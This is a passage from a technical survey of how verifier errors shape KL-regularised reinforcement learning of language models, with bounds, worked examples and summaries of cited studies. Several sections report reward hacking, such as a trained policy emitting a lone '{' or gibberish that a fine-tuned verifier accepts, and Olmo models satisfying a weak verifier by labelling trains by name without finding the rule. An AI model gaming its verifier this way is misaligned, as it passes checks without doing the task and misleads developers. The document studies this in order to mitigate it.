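For a verifier, realisability is the awkward assumption, because it lets the reward error vanish as data accumulate. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, dropped it. They assume only that some function in the learner's class is within ζ of the true reward on every prompt and answer. Their regret bound has the same logarithmic part as before plus a term proportional to Tζ²/β, so each round keeps a loss of order ζ²/β however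 long the learner continues. This is the quadratic bound again, with ζ in the role of ε, and it comes from the same integral along the path. (The paper prints the weight in the integral as 1 − λ where it should be λ, but both have an integral of one half, so the result stands.)

The setting of Hong and colleagues still differs from training against a faulty verifier. Their learner receives rewards that are right on average, and its error persists because its class of functions is too simple, whereas a model in RLVR never receives the true reward. Their learner must also be given ζ in advance or run an extra procedure that tries several values. For tasks with H steps, their bound on the persistent part grows to H³ζ²/β per episode, and they leave open whether the dependence on H must be this steep. They also point out that their condition applies to every answer, and that a KL penalty can fail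 to protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where a few answers have enormous errors.

### Loss in expected true reward

Most users of a model care about how often it is right, not its distance from π_ref, so for them the natural comparison is between the expected true rewards of π* and π̃. Replacing π* with π̃ moves an amount of probability equal to their total variation distance, and each unit moved reduces the expected true reward by at most the reward range R. By the last section's bound on that distance, the loss is at most R·tanh(ε/(2β)).

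The loss in true reward can be much larger than 2ε. Suppose a prompt has a correct answer A with reward 1 and a wrong answer B with reward 0, and the odds of A under π_ref are exp(−18), or about one in 66 million. Let β = 0.05. Optimizing the true reward multiplies the odds of A by exp(20), which brings them to exp(2), so π* gives A with probability 0.88. Now suppose the verifier scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. It still ranks them correctly, but the gap is 0.8 instead of 1, so the odds grow by a factor of only exp(16). This brings them to exp(−2), and the probability of A is 0.12.

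Expected true reward has fallen by 0.76, nearly four times 2ε. Regularised value has fallen by only 0.076. The two figures differ because of the KL penalty:

| | Under π* | Under π̃ | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.762 |
| KL penalty, β·KL from π_ref | 0.774 | 0.089 | 0.685 |
| Regularised value | 0.106 | 0.030 | 0.076 |

To give A most of the time, π* has to move so far from π_ref that the penalty cancels most of the reward. Moving and staying then score almost the same on the objective, so a modest error in the reward is enough to make staying optimal. This switch lowers the objective only slightly but loses nearly all of the correct answers.

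The effect is large only for prompts close to this tipping point. With rewards of 1 and 0, π* gives the correct answer more than half the time when the reference odds of a correct answer are above exp(−1/β). The verifier that gives 0.9 and 0.1 raises this threshold to exp(−0.8/β). At β = 0.05, the threshold rises from 1 in 485 million to 1 in 9 million. Training that works by sampling would hardly ever produce a correct answer to a prompt with odds in or near this range, so a real run would be unlikely to reach even the 0.12 in the example.

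At higher temperatures the band includes prompts that come up in practice. With β = 0.2, it runs from odds of 1 in 148 to 1 in 55. If the reference policy's odds of a correct answer are 1 in 90, the same verifier lowers the trained policy's probability of a correct answer from 0.62 to 0.38. This loss of 0.24 is also slightly more than 2ε.

The same shift in the policy can reduce true reward only slightly. When the verifier in the last section reversed the order of two answers worth 0.6 and 0.5, the probability of the better one also fell from 0.88 to 0.12. Regularised value again fell by 0.076, but expected true reward fell by no more than that, because the policy had moved probability to an answer that was almost as good.

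Expected true reward can rise while regularised value falls, as it does with the verifier that multiplies every score by 1.5. On the bag-of-balls prompt at β = 0.2, that verifier lowers regularised value by 0.008. A drop in regularised value, even a small one, therefore doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate.

### Loss against the reference policy

A developer deciding whether to train at all needs to know whether training could leave the model worse than it was. The comparison is then with π_ref, and the answer follows from the bound on regularised value in three steps. Expected true reward is never below regularised value, because the penalty is never negative, so Ẽ[r] ≥ J(π̃). Next, J(π̃) is at least J(π*) − B. Finally, J(π*) is at least J(π_ref), since π* is the maximum, and J(π_ref) equals E_ref[r], since a policy pays no penalty for staying where it is. Together these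 give

Ẽ[r] ≥ E_ref[r] − B.

Training cannot lower true reward by more than 2ε, whatever the temperature. In the example where expected reward was 0.76 lower than under π*, training still raised it from almost 0 to 0.12.

The first step drops the KL penalty. Keeping it gives Ẽ[r] ≥ E_ref[r] + β·KL(π̃‖π_ref) − B. The optimal policy moves away from π_ref only when the gain in the verifier's reward at least offsets the penalty, and when the verifier's errors are small, a large gain in its reward requires a gain in true reward. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, B is 0.1, so the policy is guaranteed a higher expected true reward than the reference once the KL divergence exceeds 2.

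A simpler argument gives the 2ε bound without needing the exact optimum. If a policy's average verifier reward is at least as high as the reference policy's, its average true reward can be at most 2ε lower, with up to ε from errors on its own answers and up to ε from errors on the reference policy's answers. This covers runs that stopped early and runs without a KL penalty.

The loss in true reward can come close to 2ε, but only when the answers involved are of similar quality. Suppose answer A has true reward 0.6 and answer B has 0.41, while the verifier gives A 0.5 and B 0.51, so its errors are at most ε = 0.1. If π_ref gives A 99.9% of the time, then at β = 0.001 the trained policy π̃ gives B about 96% of the time, and expected true reward falls from 0.60 to 0.42. If the true reward is always 1 or 0 and ε is below 0.5, the verifier still scores correct answers above wrong ones, and π̃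 is correct more often than π_ref.

### Loss against the best answer

The last comparison is with r_max, the highest true reward available. Consider a policy that draws from π_ref but keeps only the best answers. Its expected true reward is r_max, and its KL divergence from π_ref is log(1/π_ref(best answers)), where π_ref(best answers) is their total probability under π_ref. Since π* has at least as much regularised value as this policy, the steps used for the reference policy now give

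r_max − Ẽ[r] ≤ B + β·log(1/π_ref(best answers)).

The first term comes from the verifier's errors. The second comes from the KL penalty and would remain even with a perfect verifier. In the bag-of-balls example, π_ref(best answers) is 0.1, so the second term is 2.3β, which is 0.46 at β = 0.2, 0.12 at β = 0.05 and 0.02 at β = 0.01. If we use 2ε = 0.2 for the first term, the bound at these values of β is 0.66, 0.32 and 0.22. Lowering β further brings the bound closer to 0.2, but not below it.

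This bound is loose for rewards of 1 and 0. In the opening example, the policy trained on the judge's scores loses only 0.14 in true reward at β = 0.2 and almost nothing at β = 0.05. The bound is accurate for graded rewards. Suppose the best answer has true reward 1, another has 0.81, and the verifier scores them 0.9 and 0.91. At a very low temperature, the policy settles on the weaker answer and loses 0.19, just under the bound of 2ε = 0.2.

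When the best answer is very rare, a slightly worse but more common target gives a better bound. The same proof works for any set of answers whose true reward is within g of the maximum, if we add g to the bound and use the set's probability in the logarithm. Suppose π_ref writes a perfect essay once in a million attempts, but an essay within 0.05 of perfect once in a hundred. At β = 0.05, the second term is 0.69 for the perfect essay and 0.23 for the larger set, or 0.28 after adding g = 0.05.

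A very low temperature does not always give the best guarantee. With ε²/(2β) as its first term, the bound has one part that grows as β falls and another that shrinks. If π_ref gives a best answer half the time and ε = 0.1, the bound is smallest at β ≈ 0.085, where it is 0.12, compared with 0.2 in the limit of zero temperature. In this case π_ref is good enough that the protection from staying near it outweighs the gain from following the verifier more closely. A positive temperature no longer improves the guarantee once the best answers have a probability below about 0.14 under π_ref.

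The next table gives all four measures for the two examples in which the probability of the better answer falls from 0.88 to 0.12. Both use ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05.

| Loss | Rare correct answer (rewards 1 and 0) | Bound | Two similar answers (rewards 0.6 and 0.5) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised value | 0.076 | 0.10 | 0.076 | 0.10 |
| Expected reward, against π* | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
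| Expected reward, against π_ref | −0.12 (a gain) | 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.10 |
| Expected reward, against the best answer | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.088 | 0.13 |

Only the first row is the same for both. The figures in the first example are large because π_ref almost never gives the correct answer, so even with a perfect verifier, the policy must move far from π_ref to give that answer often.

### How large an error a severe failure needs

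If the verifier's score is within a small ε of the true reward for every answer, optimising hard against that score can't ruin the true reward. In the limit of zero temperature, the policy gives only the answers that the verifier scores highest. Such an answer has a true reward of at least its verifier score minus ε. Its verifier score is at least that of the truly best answer, which is at least r_max − ε. So its true reward is within 2ε of the maximum. The same argument applies to any method of finding high-scoring answers, including drawing thousands of samples and keeping the one the verifier scores highest.

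A developer can also use the bound to infer a minimum size for the verifier's largest error from the fall in true reward. If training raises the average verifier reward while the average true reward falls by 0.5, some answer must have an error of at least 0.25. When strong optimisation makes true reward fall sharply, the verifier has a large error on at least one answer, even if its errors looked small on every answer anyone checked.

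A pass/fail verifier can be wrong by a full point, so the bounds on the loss can be large. In the last section, one verifier accepted the common wrong answer 1/2 to the bag-of-balls prompt. At β = 0.2, this single mistake lowers expected true reward by 0.70 relative to π* and regularised value by 0.48. Since the verifier's only error is to accept a wrong answer, the quadratic bound on the loss in regularised value is 1/(8β), or 0.625, and the actual loss of 0.48 is not far below it.

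Each prompt can have its own ε, and the overall loss is the average of the losses on each prompt. Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a verifier is off by at most 0.02 on 90% of prompts but can be off by as much as 1 on the other 10%. If the trained policy is the exact optimum for each prompt, its average true reward can be at most 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.136 below the reference policy's. Nearly three quarters of that maximum loss comes from the 10% of prompts where the verifier can make large errors.

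## Why further training fits the verifier and not the truth

On the bag-of-balls prompt at β = 0.2, a verifier that also accepts the common wrong answer 1/2 lowers the optimal policy's accuracy from 94% to 25%. A developer who sees the low accuracy might train for longer, collect more data or switch to a larger model. All three bring the trained policy closer to π̃, the optimal policy under this verifier, which is itself only 25% accurate.

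### Verifier error and training error

Write π_θ for the policy that a real run produces, where θ stands for the model's parameters. The argument has three premises:

1. Training uses only the verifier's scores, so the value it can raise is J̃.
2. J̃ has a single best policy, π̃, and by the value identity π_θ falls short of it by exactly β·KL(π_θ‖π̃). A gain in J̃ is therefore the same thing as a smaller divergence from π̃.
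3. The loss of π̃ itself depends only on r, r̃, β and π_ref, and training changes none of them.

The proof of the 2ε bound for π̃ extends to π_θ if its loss is split into three differences:

J(π*) − J(π_θ) = [J(π*) − J̃(π*)] + [J̃(π*) − J̃(π_θ)] + [J̃(π_θ) − J(π_θ)].

The outer brackets each compare one policy under the two rewards, so neither exceeds ε. The middle bracket is at most J̃(π̃) − J̃(π_θ), because no policy has a higher J̃ than π̃, and that difference is β·KL(π_θ‖π̃). Hence

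J(π*) − J(π_θ) ≤ 2ε + β·KL(π_θ‖π̃).

The 2ε term is the verifier error, and the KL term is the training error. With ε = 0.1 and a training error of 0.3, the loss is at most 0.5. Reducing the training error to 0.01 lowers the limit to 0.21, and perfect training lowers it to 0.2.

For their own method, Shu and colleagues further divide the training error into four parts. The first is the distance from the target to the nearest policy the model can represent, which a larger model reduces. The second comes from the limited sample of prompts and answers, and the third from estimating Z. More data reduces both. The fourth is the error left by incomplete optimisation. Shu and colleagues treat the verifier's reward as the goal, so none of these parts measures how far that reward is from the true reward.

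At high temperatures the 2ε is too pessimistic, as it was for π̃. Write Ẽ[Δ] and E_θ[Δ] for the averages of the error Δ over answers from π̃ and π_θ. Then

J(π̃) − J(π_θ) = β·KL(π_θ‖π̃) − (Ẽ[Δ] − E_θ[Δ]).

The two averages differ by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the policies. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds that distance by √(KL/2). Adding the quadratic bound ε²/(2β) on the loss of π̃ gives a perfect square:

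J(π*) − J(π_θ) ≤ (ε/√(2β) + √(β·KL(π_θ‖π̃)))².

At β = 1, with ε = 0.1 and a training error of 0.005, this bound limits the loss to 0.02, compared with 0.205 under the first bound. The new limit still doesn't go to zero as the training error does.

The premise about what training raises is the weakest, since GRPO does not optimise J̃ exactly. Gupta and Joshi point to an idealised proof that GRPO makes success more likely than under the reference policy. The proof holds for any pass/fail reward, so "success" means passing the verifier and includes false positives. The premise that the loss of π̃ is fixed fails if someone repairs the verifier during the run, for instance by correcting the answer key. The verifier error then shrinks because the repair adds information about the true reward, which more optimisation against the old scores can't supply.

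### When stopping early helps

The bound on the loss in true reward falls as training proceeds, but the actual loss can rise. By the identity above, π_θ has a higher true value than π̃ whenever the verifier overrates π̃'s answers more than π_θ's, on average, by a margin larger than the training error.

Suppose a judge grades solutions to a mathematics prompt. A short solution has a true reward of 1, but the judge gives it 0.8. A padded solution, with needless steps and a small mistake, has a true reward of 0.6, but the judge gives it 1. Every other answer has a true reward of 0, and the judge gives it 0. The reference policy produces these three kinds of answer with probabilities 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75, and β = 0.05. The Boltzmann policy for the judge's scores at temperature 0.2 will serve as an example of an undertrained policy.

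| Policy | Short | Padded | Other | Verifier reward | True reward | True value J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Undertrained policy | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| π̃ | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The undertrained policy has a training error of 0.07, but the judge overrates its answers by only 0.04 on average, compared with 0.36 for π̃'s. Its true value is therefore higher than π̃'s by (0.36 − 0.04) − 0.07 = 0.25.

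True reward rises and then falls because the mix of answers changes during training. Let a be one over the temperature. As a grows, the expected true reward of the Boltzmann policy for r̃ changes at the rate Cov(r, r̃), the covariance of the two rewards over that policy's answers. Early on, this covariance is positive mostly because the judge correctly scores both short and padded solutions above worthless answers. Once the worthless answers are nearly gone, the main remaining difference is between short and padded solutions. The judge ranks these in the wrong order, so the covariance becomes negative and true reward falls.

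Stopping early does not always help. With the verifier that accepts 1/2, the share of correct answers rises throughout the same kind of path, from 10% to 25%. Regularised value, however, rises from 0.10 to a peak of 0.14, when the policy passes the verifier 70% of the time, and then falls to 0.08.

The verifier's scores rise throughout training, so a developer can't use them to decide when to stop. That decision requires a better measure of the true reward, at least on a sample of answers. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a held-out "gold" reward as this measure. The highest gold reward reached by their own method, which adjusts the reward and adds no explicit KL penalty, was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A developer would get these results by stopping each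 run at its best point, which is hard to find without the gold reward.

### Repeated rounds

When each trained policy becomes the reference for the next round, K exact rounds at temperature β give the same policy as one round at β/K, by the result of Shu and colleagues. On the bag-of-balls prompt with a perfect verifier and β = 1, five rounds raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.10 to 0.23, 0.45, 0.69, 0.86 and then 0.94. A single round at β = 0.2 also gives 0.94.

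Training in rounds helps because later samples come from a better policy. Suppose the reference policy is right once in a thousand attempts and a developer can draw 40 samples. If all 40 come from the reference policy, the chance of seeing at least one correct answer is 4%. If the developer draws eight in each of five rounds at β = 1, and each round's update is exact, the chance is 49%. Real updates fall short of this, since a model can hardly learn from an answer it has not yet sampled. The same calculation applies to a rare wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

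What rounds do to verifier errors depends on whether the errors repeat. If Δ_k is the error in round k, the final policy is proportional to

π_ref(y)·exp([K·r(y) + Δ_1(y) + … + Δ_K(y)]/β).

Over K rounds, a persistent error adds up to KΔ(y), so the bound on the log-ratio grows to 2Kε/β. The true reward is also multiplied by K, so extra rounds never improve the ratio of signal to error. If the errors are instead redrawn independently each round with mean zero, their sum typically grows only as √K.

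Suppose two answers have true rewards that differ by 0.05, with errors of 0.1 in size, β = 1 and K = 100. The true reward moves the log-odds by 5 toward the better answer. A persistent error that underrates the better answer and overrates the worse one moves them by 20 toward the worse answer, so the policy almost always gives the worse answer. If each error is instead redrawn independently every time, with equal chances of +0.1 and −0.1, the combined effect on the log-odds is typically about 1.4, and the policy almost always gives the better answer.

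The same averaging occurs in reinforcement learning more generally, where the errors are in the learner's own estimates of how good each action is. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) notes that these errors cancel over many rounds only under specific conditions, such as when each has mean zero given everything before it. *StaQ* (2025) argues that this may not hold in practice, because successive rounds reuse the same neural network and much of the same data, so their errors are correlated. In a test on simple environments, however, the averaged error did fall below the latest one as the rounds went on. A verifier's errors are less likely to cancel. An answer checker that rejects 12/36 will reject it in every round. A language model used as a judge can give varying verdicts on the same answer, and that variation averages out, but any consistent preference for padded solutions remains.

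### Training without a KL penalty

Many runs set the KL penalty to zero. The objective is then expected verifier reward alone, and any policy that gives only top-scoring answers maximises it. Such a run still starts from π_ref and takes a limited number of steps, which keeps it from reaching such a policy. In an idealised version, each step multiplies π(y) by exp(η·r̃(y)) for a small step size η and renormalises. After T steps the policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(ηT·r̃(y)), which is the Boltzmann policy at temperature 1/(ηT). Here ηT replaces 1/β, so doubling the number of steps halves the effective temperature.

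This idealised update is the natural policy gradient. It is impractical for language models because it requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* The ordinary policy gradient behaves differently. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified model that, in its most basic form, has one adjustable score, or logit, per answer. When training raises expected verifier reward without a KL penalty, each logit changes at the rate

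π(y) · (r̃(y) − average verifier reward).

The natural gradient lacks the factor π(y). With it, common answers gain faster than rare ones that have the same reward.

The effect is large on the bag-of-balls prompt with the verifier that accepts 1/2. The reference policy gives 1/2 three times as often as the correct answer. That ratio stays constant on the Boltzmann path but grows under the ordinary gradient. In a numerical solution of the equation that treats the remaining answers as one, the probability of a correct answer rises from 10% to about 12.5%, then falls to about 4% by the time 99% of answers pass the verifier. The analogy between training length and 1/β therefore correctly predicts the direction in which training moves the policy, but a real run can end up giving the correct answer less often than the matching Boltzmann policy.

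### When a less accurate reward trains faster

The claim so far is about the policy that training would eventually reach. Most runs stop well before that point, so how fast the policy improves also matters, and a more accurate reward does not always speed this up.

Razin and colleagues measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. They show that accuracy is a poor guide to training speed, which depends on reward variance, or how much the scores vary across the answers the policy currently gives. If the likely answers all get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero and stays small for a long time. Razin and colleagues prove that, as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. This bound applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training.

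A reward model can therefore rank every pair of answers correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow, if it gives the likely answers nearly equal scores. Another can rank almost every pair wrongly and make training fast, if it scores one good answer much higher than the rest. Which reward model works best also depends on the starting policy, since the same scores can vary widely over one policy's answers and hardly at all over another's. The last two results assume a separate logit for every answer, and all of them assume exact gradients.

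Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They compared five learned rewards, the true reward, and a version of the true reward that ranked answers the same way but gave them closer scores, all on a common scale. The version with closer scores had perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11, and it raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. One learned reward had a variance of 0.63 and ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass over the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.

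For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward did better than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. But Razin and colleagues also report that with long enough training on a learned reward, true reward levels off sooner and may fall. The claim that further training fits the verifier and not the truth therefore applies only to runs long enough for the verifier's errors to outweigh differences in training speed.

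Shang and colleagues go further and sort individual errors by their effect on how fast true reward rises.

| Effect | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Training ends on the bad answer |
| Harmful | A common bad answer gets a middling score | Training stalls on it for a time |
| Benign | The wrong score is below the policy's initial average | The answer generally gains no probability |
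| Benign | The answer is very unlikely under the initial policy | It contributes little to the gradient |
| Beneficial | A common mediocre answer scores too low | Training no longer stalls on it |

Errors of the first kind are not benign when they give the best answer a low score, because they can keep training from finding it.

The beneficial case depends on the factor π(y) in the logit equation. Suppose the best answer has true reward 1, a much more common mediocre answer has 0.8, and all others have −1. Training on the true reward first moves almost all probability to the mediocre answer, since it is common and better than average. The gradient then nearly vanishes, so training takes a very long time to shift probability to the best answer. If the verifier wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves probability directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time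 saved grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability falls.

One test of this idea trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts that each set two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. A response counted as correct only if it met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving a point only for meeting both could teach both. With some pairs of unequal difficulty, though, the half points taught both constraints quickly. Either scheme tended to work when the two constraints were about equally easy.

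The beneficial error is large as measured by ε, since it misjudges an answer by 1.8 points, but it leaves the best answer with the highest score. It therefore changes how long training takes to reach that answer, but not whether training reaches it. Whether the errors on unlikely answers stay benign depends on the length of the run. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors barely move the policy up to time T if the affected answers start with a low enough probability, but the probability their theorem requires shrinks exponentially with T. So in their setting too, an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a longer one.

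### Runs in which the two rewards part

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tracks verifier reward and an estimate of true reward over the same training runs. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on mathematics problems using GRPO with a KL coefficient of zero. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked the answers it rejected. GPT-4o's judgments of the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint provided the estimate of true reward. These judgments agreed closely with those of human graders, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.93.

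Fine-tuning made the small model a better verifier on a fixed set of answers. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and its precision also rose. When it was used to train the policy, its reward followed GPT-4o's verdicts for about 450 steps. Then the verifier's reward jumped, and the reward according to GPT-4o later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Even the best checkpoint of this run averaged 55.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone and 57.3 with the small model before fine-tuning.

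The split also appeared on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another set of mathematics problems, it appeared at step 400, and the best score was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rules alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science, it appeared after about 200 steps, and the gap reached about 0.2. There was no split with a different verifier that outputs a verdict without written reasoning, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's through 550 steps.

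The small model without fine-tuning also caused no split, although a separate test found that empty symbols such as "{" fooled it 24% of the time. The researchers suggest that the policy was too weak to discover this error. If so, a stronger policy might have found it.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs that differ only in the verifier. Each task describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound, and the model must find the rule behind the labels. If train 0 has a red car and goes east while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a valid rule is "trains with a red car go east." The weaker verifier checks only whether the output gives the right label for each train, so it also accepts "train 0 goes east." The stricter verifier renames the trains and cars before it checks, so a real rule still passes but an answer that just labels trains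 by name fails.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with a weaker verifier and one with a stricter verifier. They recorded the rewards from both verifiers in each run, on a scale up to 10. In the run with the weaker verifier, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The weaker verifier's reward then kept climbing while the stricter one's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero. More training with the weaker verifier did not help the first model find rules.

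The released 32-billion-parameter models fit this pattern, though less clearly. Olmo 3 produced no such lists on 1,000 test tasks. Olmo 3.1, which had the same training setup but a longer reinforcement learning phase, produced 13.

The Boltzmann path predicts the late onset in these runs for an exploit that starts out rare. If the reference policy gives an accepted wrong answer once in a million attempts, and its usual answers to that prompt fail, the odds of the exploit must grow by a factor of about a million before it makes up half of the policy's answers. That takes ηT of about 14, since exp(13.8) is about a million. At half that training length, the exploit appears in only about one in a thousand answers, and the verifier's reward and the true reward look the same.

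## Errors that are small on average but large on rare answers

Developers usually test a verifier on a sample of answers from the reference policy. This estimates the average error, but a uniform bound ε has to cover the largest error on any answer. A verifier with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong about one rare answer, and that is enough to make the trained policy perform badly.

Suppose nearly all answers to a prompt have a true reward of 0.5, and the verifier scores them correctly. One flawed answer has a true reward of 0, but the verifier gives it 1.5, and the reference policy π_ref produces it once in a million attempts. The root-mean-square error under π_ref is 1.5 × √(10⁻⁶), or 0.0015. A test on 10,000 sampled answers has a 1% chance of including the flawed one, so the verifier will almost certainly look perfect.

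At β = 0.05, the flawed answer's lead of one point multiplies its odds by exp(20), or about 485 million. This raises them from one in a million to about 485 to 1, so π̃ produces the flawed answer 99.8% of the time, and expected true reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.001. The change is abrupt as β falls. The flawed answer's probability is only 2% at β = 0.1 and passes one half at β ≈ 0.072. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same effect in preference training, where a few rare answers with extreme rewards can dominate the exponential weights as optimisation gets stronger.

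### The change-of-measure bound

A bound based on average error has to account for how much the policy favours rare answers. Let Δ = r̃ − r be the error, as before, and let σ_e be its standard deviation under π_ref, or its spread. Write w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) for the factor by which a policy raises the probability of an answer. Under π_ref, this factor has an average of 1, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence:

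χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y)·(w(y) − 1)².

The verifier gain of π is the rise in expected verifier reward compared with π_ref, and the true gain is the rise in expected true reward. They differ by the change in the average error. An average under π is an average under π_ref with each answer weighted by w, so

verifier gain − true gain = E_ref[(w − 1)·(Δ − E_ref[Δ])].

Subtracting the mean error makes no difference here, because w − 1 averages zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-squares, which gives

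|verifier gain − true gain| ≤ σ_e·√χ².

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) proves this for robots that choose among sampled plans, but the proof works for any policy. The paper also shows that no smaller bound holds. An error reaches the bound if it overrates each answer in proportion to w − 1, the extra weight that the policy gives that answer. The flawed answer above is such a case. Its √χ² is 998, and the verifier gain of 0.998 exceeds the true gain of −0.499 by 1.497, which equals the bound.

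A policy that draws from π_ref but keeps only answers from a set of probability p has χ² = 1/p − 1. With σ_e = 0.0015, the gap between the two gains is at most 0.0015 if the policy keeps the top half of answers, and at most 0.015 if it keeps the top 1%. Such a small average error can cause a large loss only if the policy concentrates on answers that π_ref very rarely produces.

Computing the bound requires σ_e, but a test sample can miss the answers that determine it. A developer can still get a conservative upper limit on σ_e by assuming a maximum error size. If 10,000 sampled answers contain no errors, the true error rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If no error exceeds 1.5, σ_e is then at most 1.5 × √0.0003, or about 0.026. This limit is 17 times the actual σ_e, but with it the gap is still at most 0.026 for a policy that keeps the top half of answers.

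### The best search strength when only the spread is known

Suppose a developer knows only that the spread of the errors is at most s. The true gain of a policy is then at least

verifier gain − s·√χ²,

and this is the most that anyone can guarantee, since some error with that spread reaches the bound. Staying at π_ref guarantees a gain of zero. Bakshi and Bose's main theorem identifies the policy with the largest guarantee.

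If s is at least as large as the spread of the verifier's own scores, no policy is guaranteed a gain in true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, applied to r̃ instead of Δ, the verifier gain is at most the spread of the scores times √χ², so the subtracted term is always at least as large. All the variation in the scores could then be error, with every answer equally good. The opening example meets this condition despite its tiny average error, because under π_ref the scores have a spread of 0.001 and the errors have a spread of 0.0015.

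If s is smaller than the spread of the scores, the best policy has the weights

w(y) = max(0, (r̃(y) − c)/λ),

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. A lower λ means a harder search, and the best value satisfies λ·√χ² = s. The guarantee rises as the search gets harder up to this point, and falls beyond it. These weights also maximise expected verifier reward minus (λ/2)·χ². Unlike Boltzmann weights, they increase linearly with the score, and they drop to zero for answers that score below c.

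Suppose half of the ordinary answers are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and all are scored correctly. The flawed answer is still worth 0 and has a probability of one in a million, but now scores 2. The spread of the errors is 0.002. With s set to that value, the best λ is about 0.0017, and the policy gives the flawed answer 0.06% of the time and a good answer nearly always. The Boltzmann policy at β = 0.05 gives the flawed answer 99.9% of the time.

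Because a pass/fail verifier gives all passing answers the same score, a policy gets the best guarantee by giving only passing answers if s is below the spread of the verdicts, and by staying at π_ref otherwise. On the bag-of-balls prompt, the verifier that also accepts 1/2 passes 40% of the reference policy's answers. Its verdicts have a spread of 0.49 and its errors a spread of 0.46, so a policy that gives only passing answers has a guaranteed gain of 0.04. The policy's actual gain is 0.15, since accuracy rises from 10% to 25%.

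### Verifiers that correlate with the true reward

The scores of a model trained on human preferences have no natural scale, so the size of an error means little by itself. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead describe such a score by its correlation with the true reward under the starting policy. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a positively correlated score ends up with less true reward than the starting policy had. Even a correlation near 1 doesn't prevent this. In the example with good, poor and flawed answers, the correlation is 0.99999, and expected true reward still falls from 0.5 to about 0.001 at β = 0.05.

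Let ρ be the correlation, and measure each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under π_ref. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues is that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·[verifier gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

The theorem follows from the change-of-measure argument. If both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under π_ref, the variance of r̃ − ρ·r is 1 − ρ². Changing the policy from π_ref to π can therefore raise the average of r̃ − ρ·r by at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²), and rearranging this bound gives the theorem. The penalty needed is weaker when the correlation ρ is higher, and no penalty is needed when ρ = 1.

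Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation ρ. With g for the verifier gain, their bound is

true gain ≥ ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − g²).

The correlation ρ determines how much true reward changes with the verifier's score. The worst case applies only to the part of the policy's movement that the score doesn't explain, χ² − g². At ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 0.9, the bound of Liu and colleagues is 0.46 and the earlier one is 0.38. At g = 1, the bounds are 0.8 and 0.5. Here g equals √χ², so the unexplained part is zero and the true gain is exactly ρ·√χ². This happens with the linear weights of Bakshi and Bose, as long as none of them drops to zero.

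Liu and colleagues train a policy against this worst case. In their simulated environments, it had a higher worst-case reward than a policy trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Both methods need a value for ρ. A modest sample from π_ref would almost certainly not include the flawed answer in the example, so the estimate of ρ would be exactly 1, which removes the penalty.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

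Most training penalises KL divergence rather than χ². The KL divergence also limits the gap between the two gains, but only under an assumption about how rare large errors are. Statisticians call the error sub-Gaussian with constant σ if

E_ref[exp(t·(Δ − E_ref[Δ]))] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every t.

The tails of such an error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

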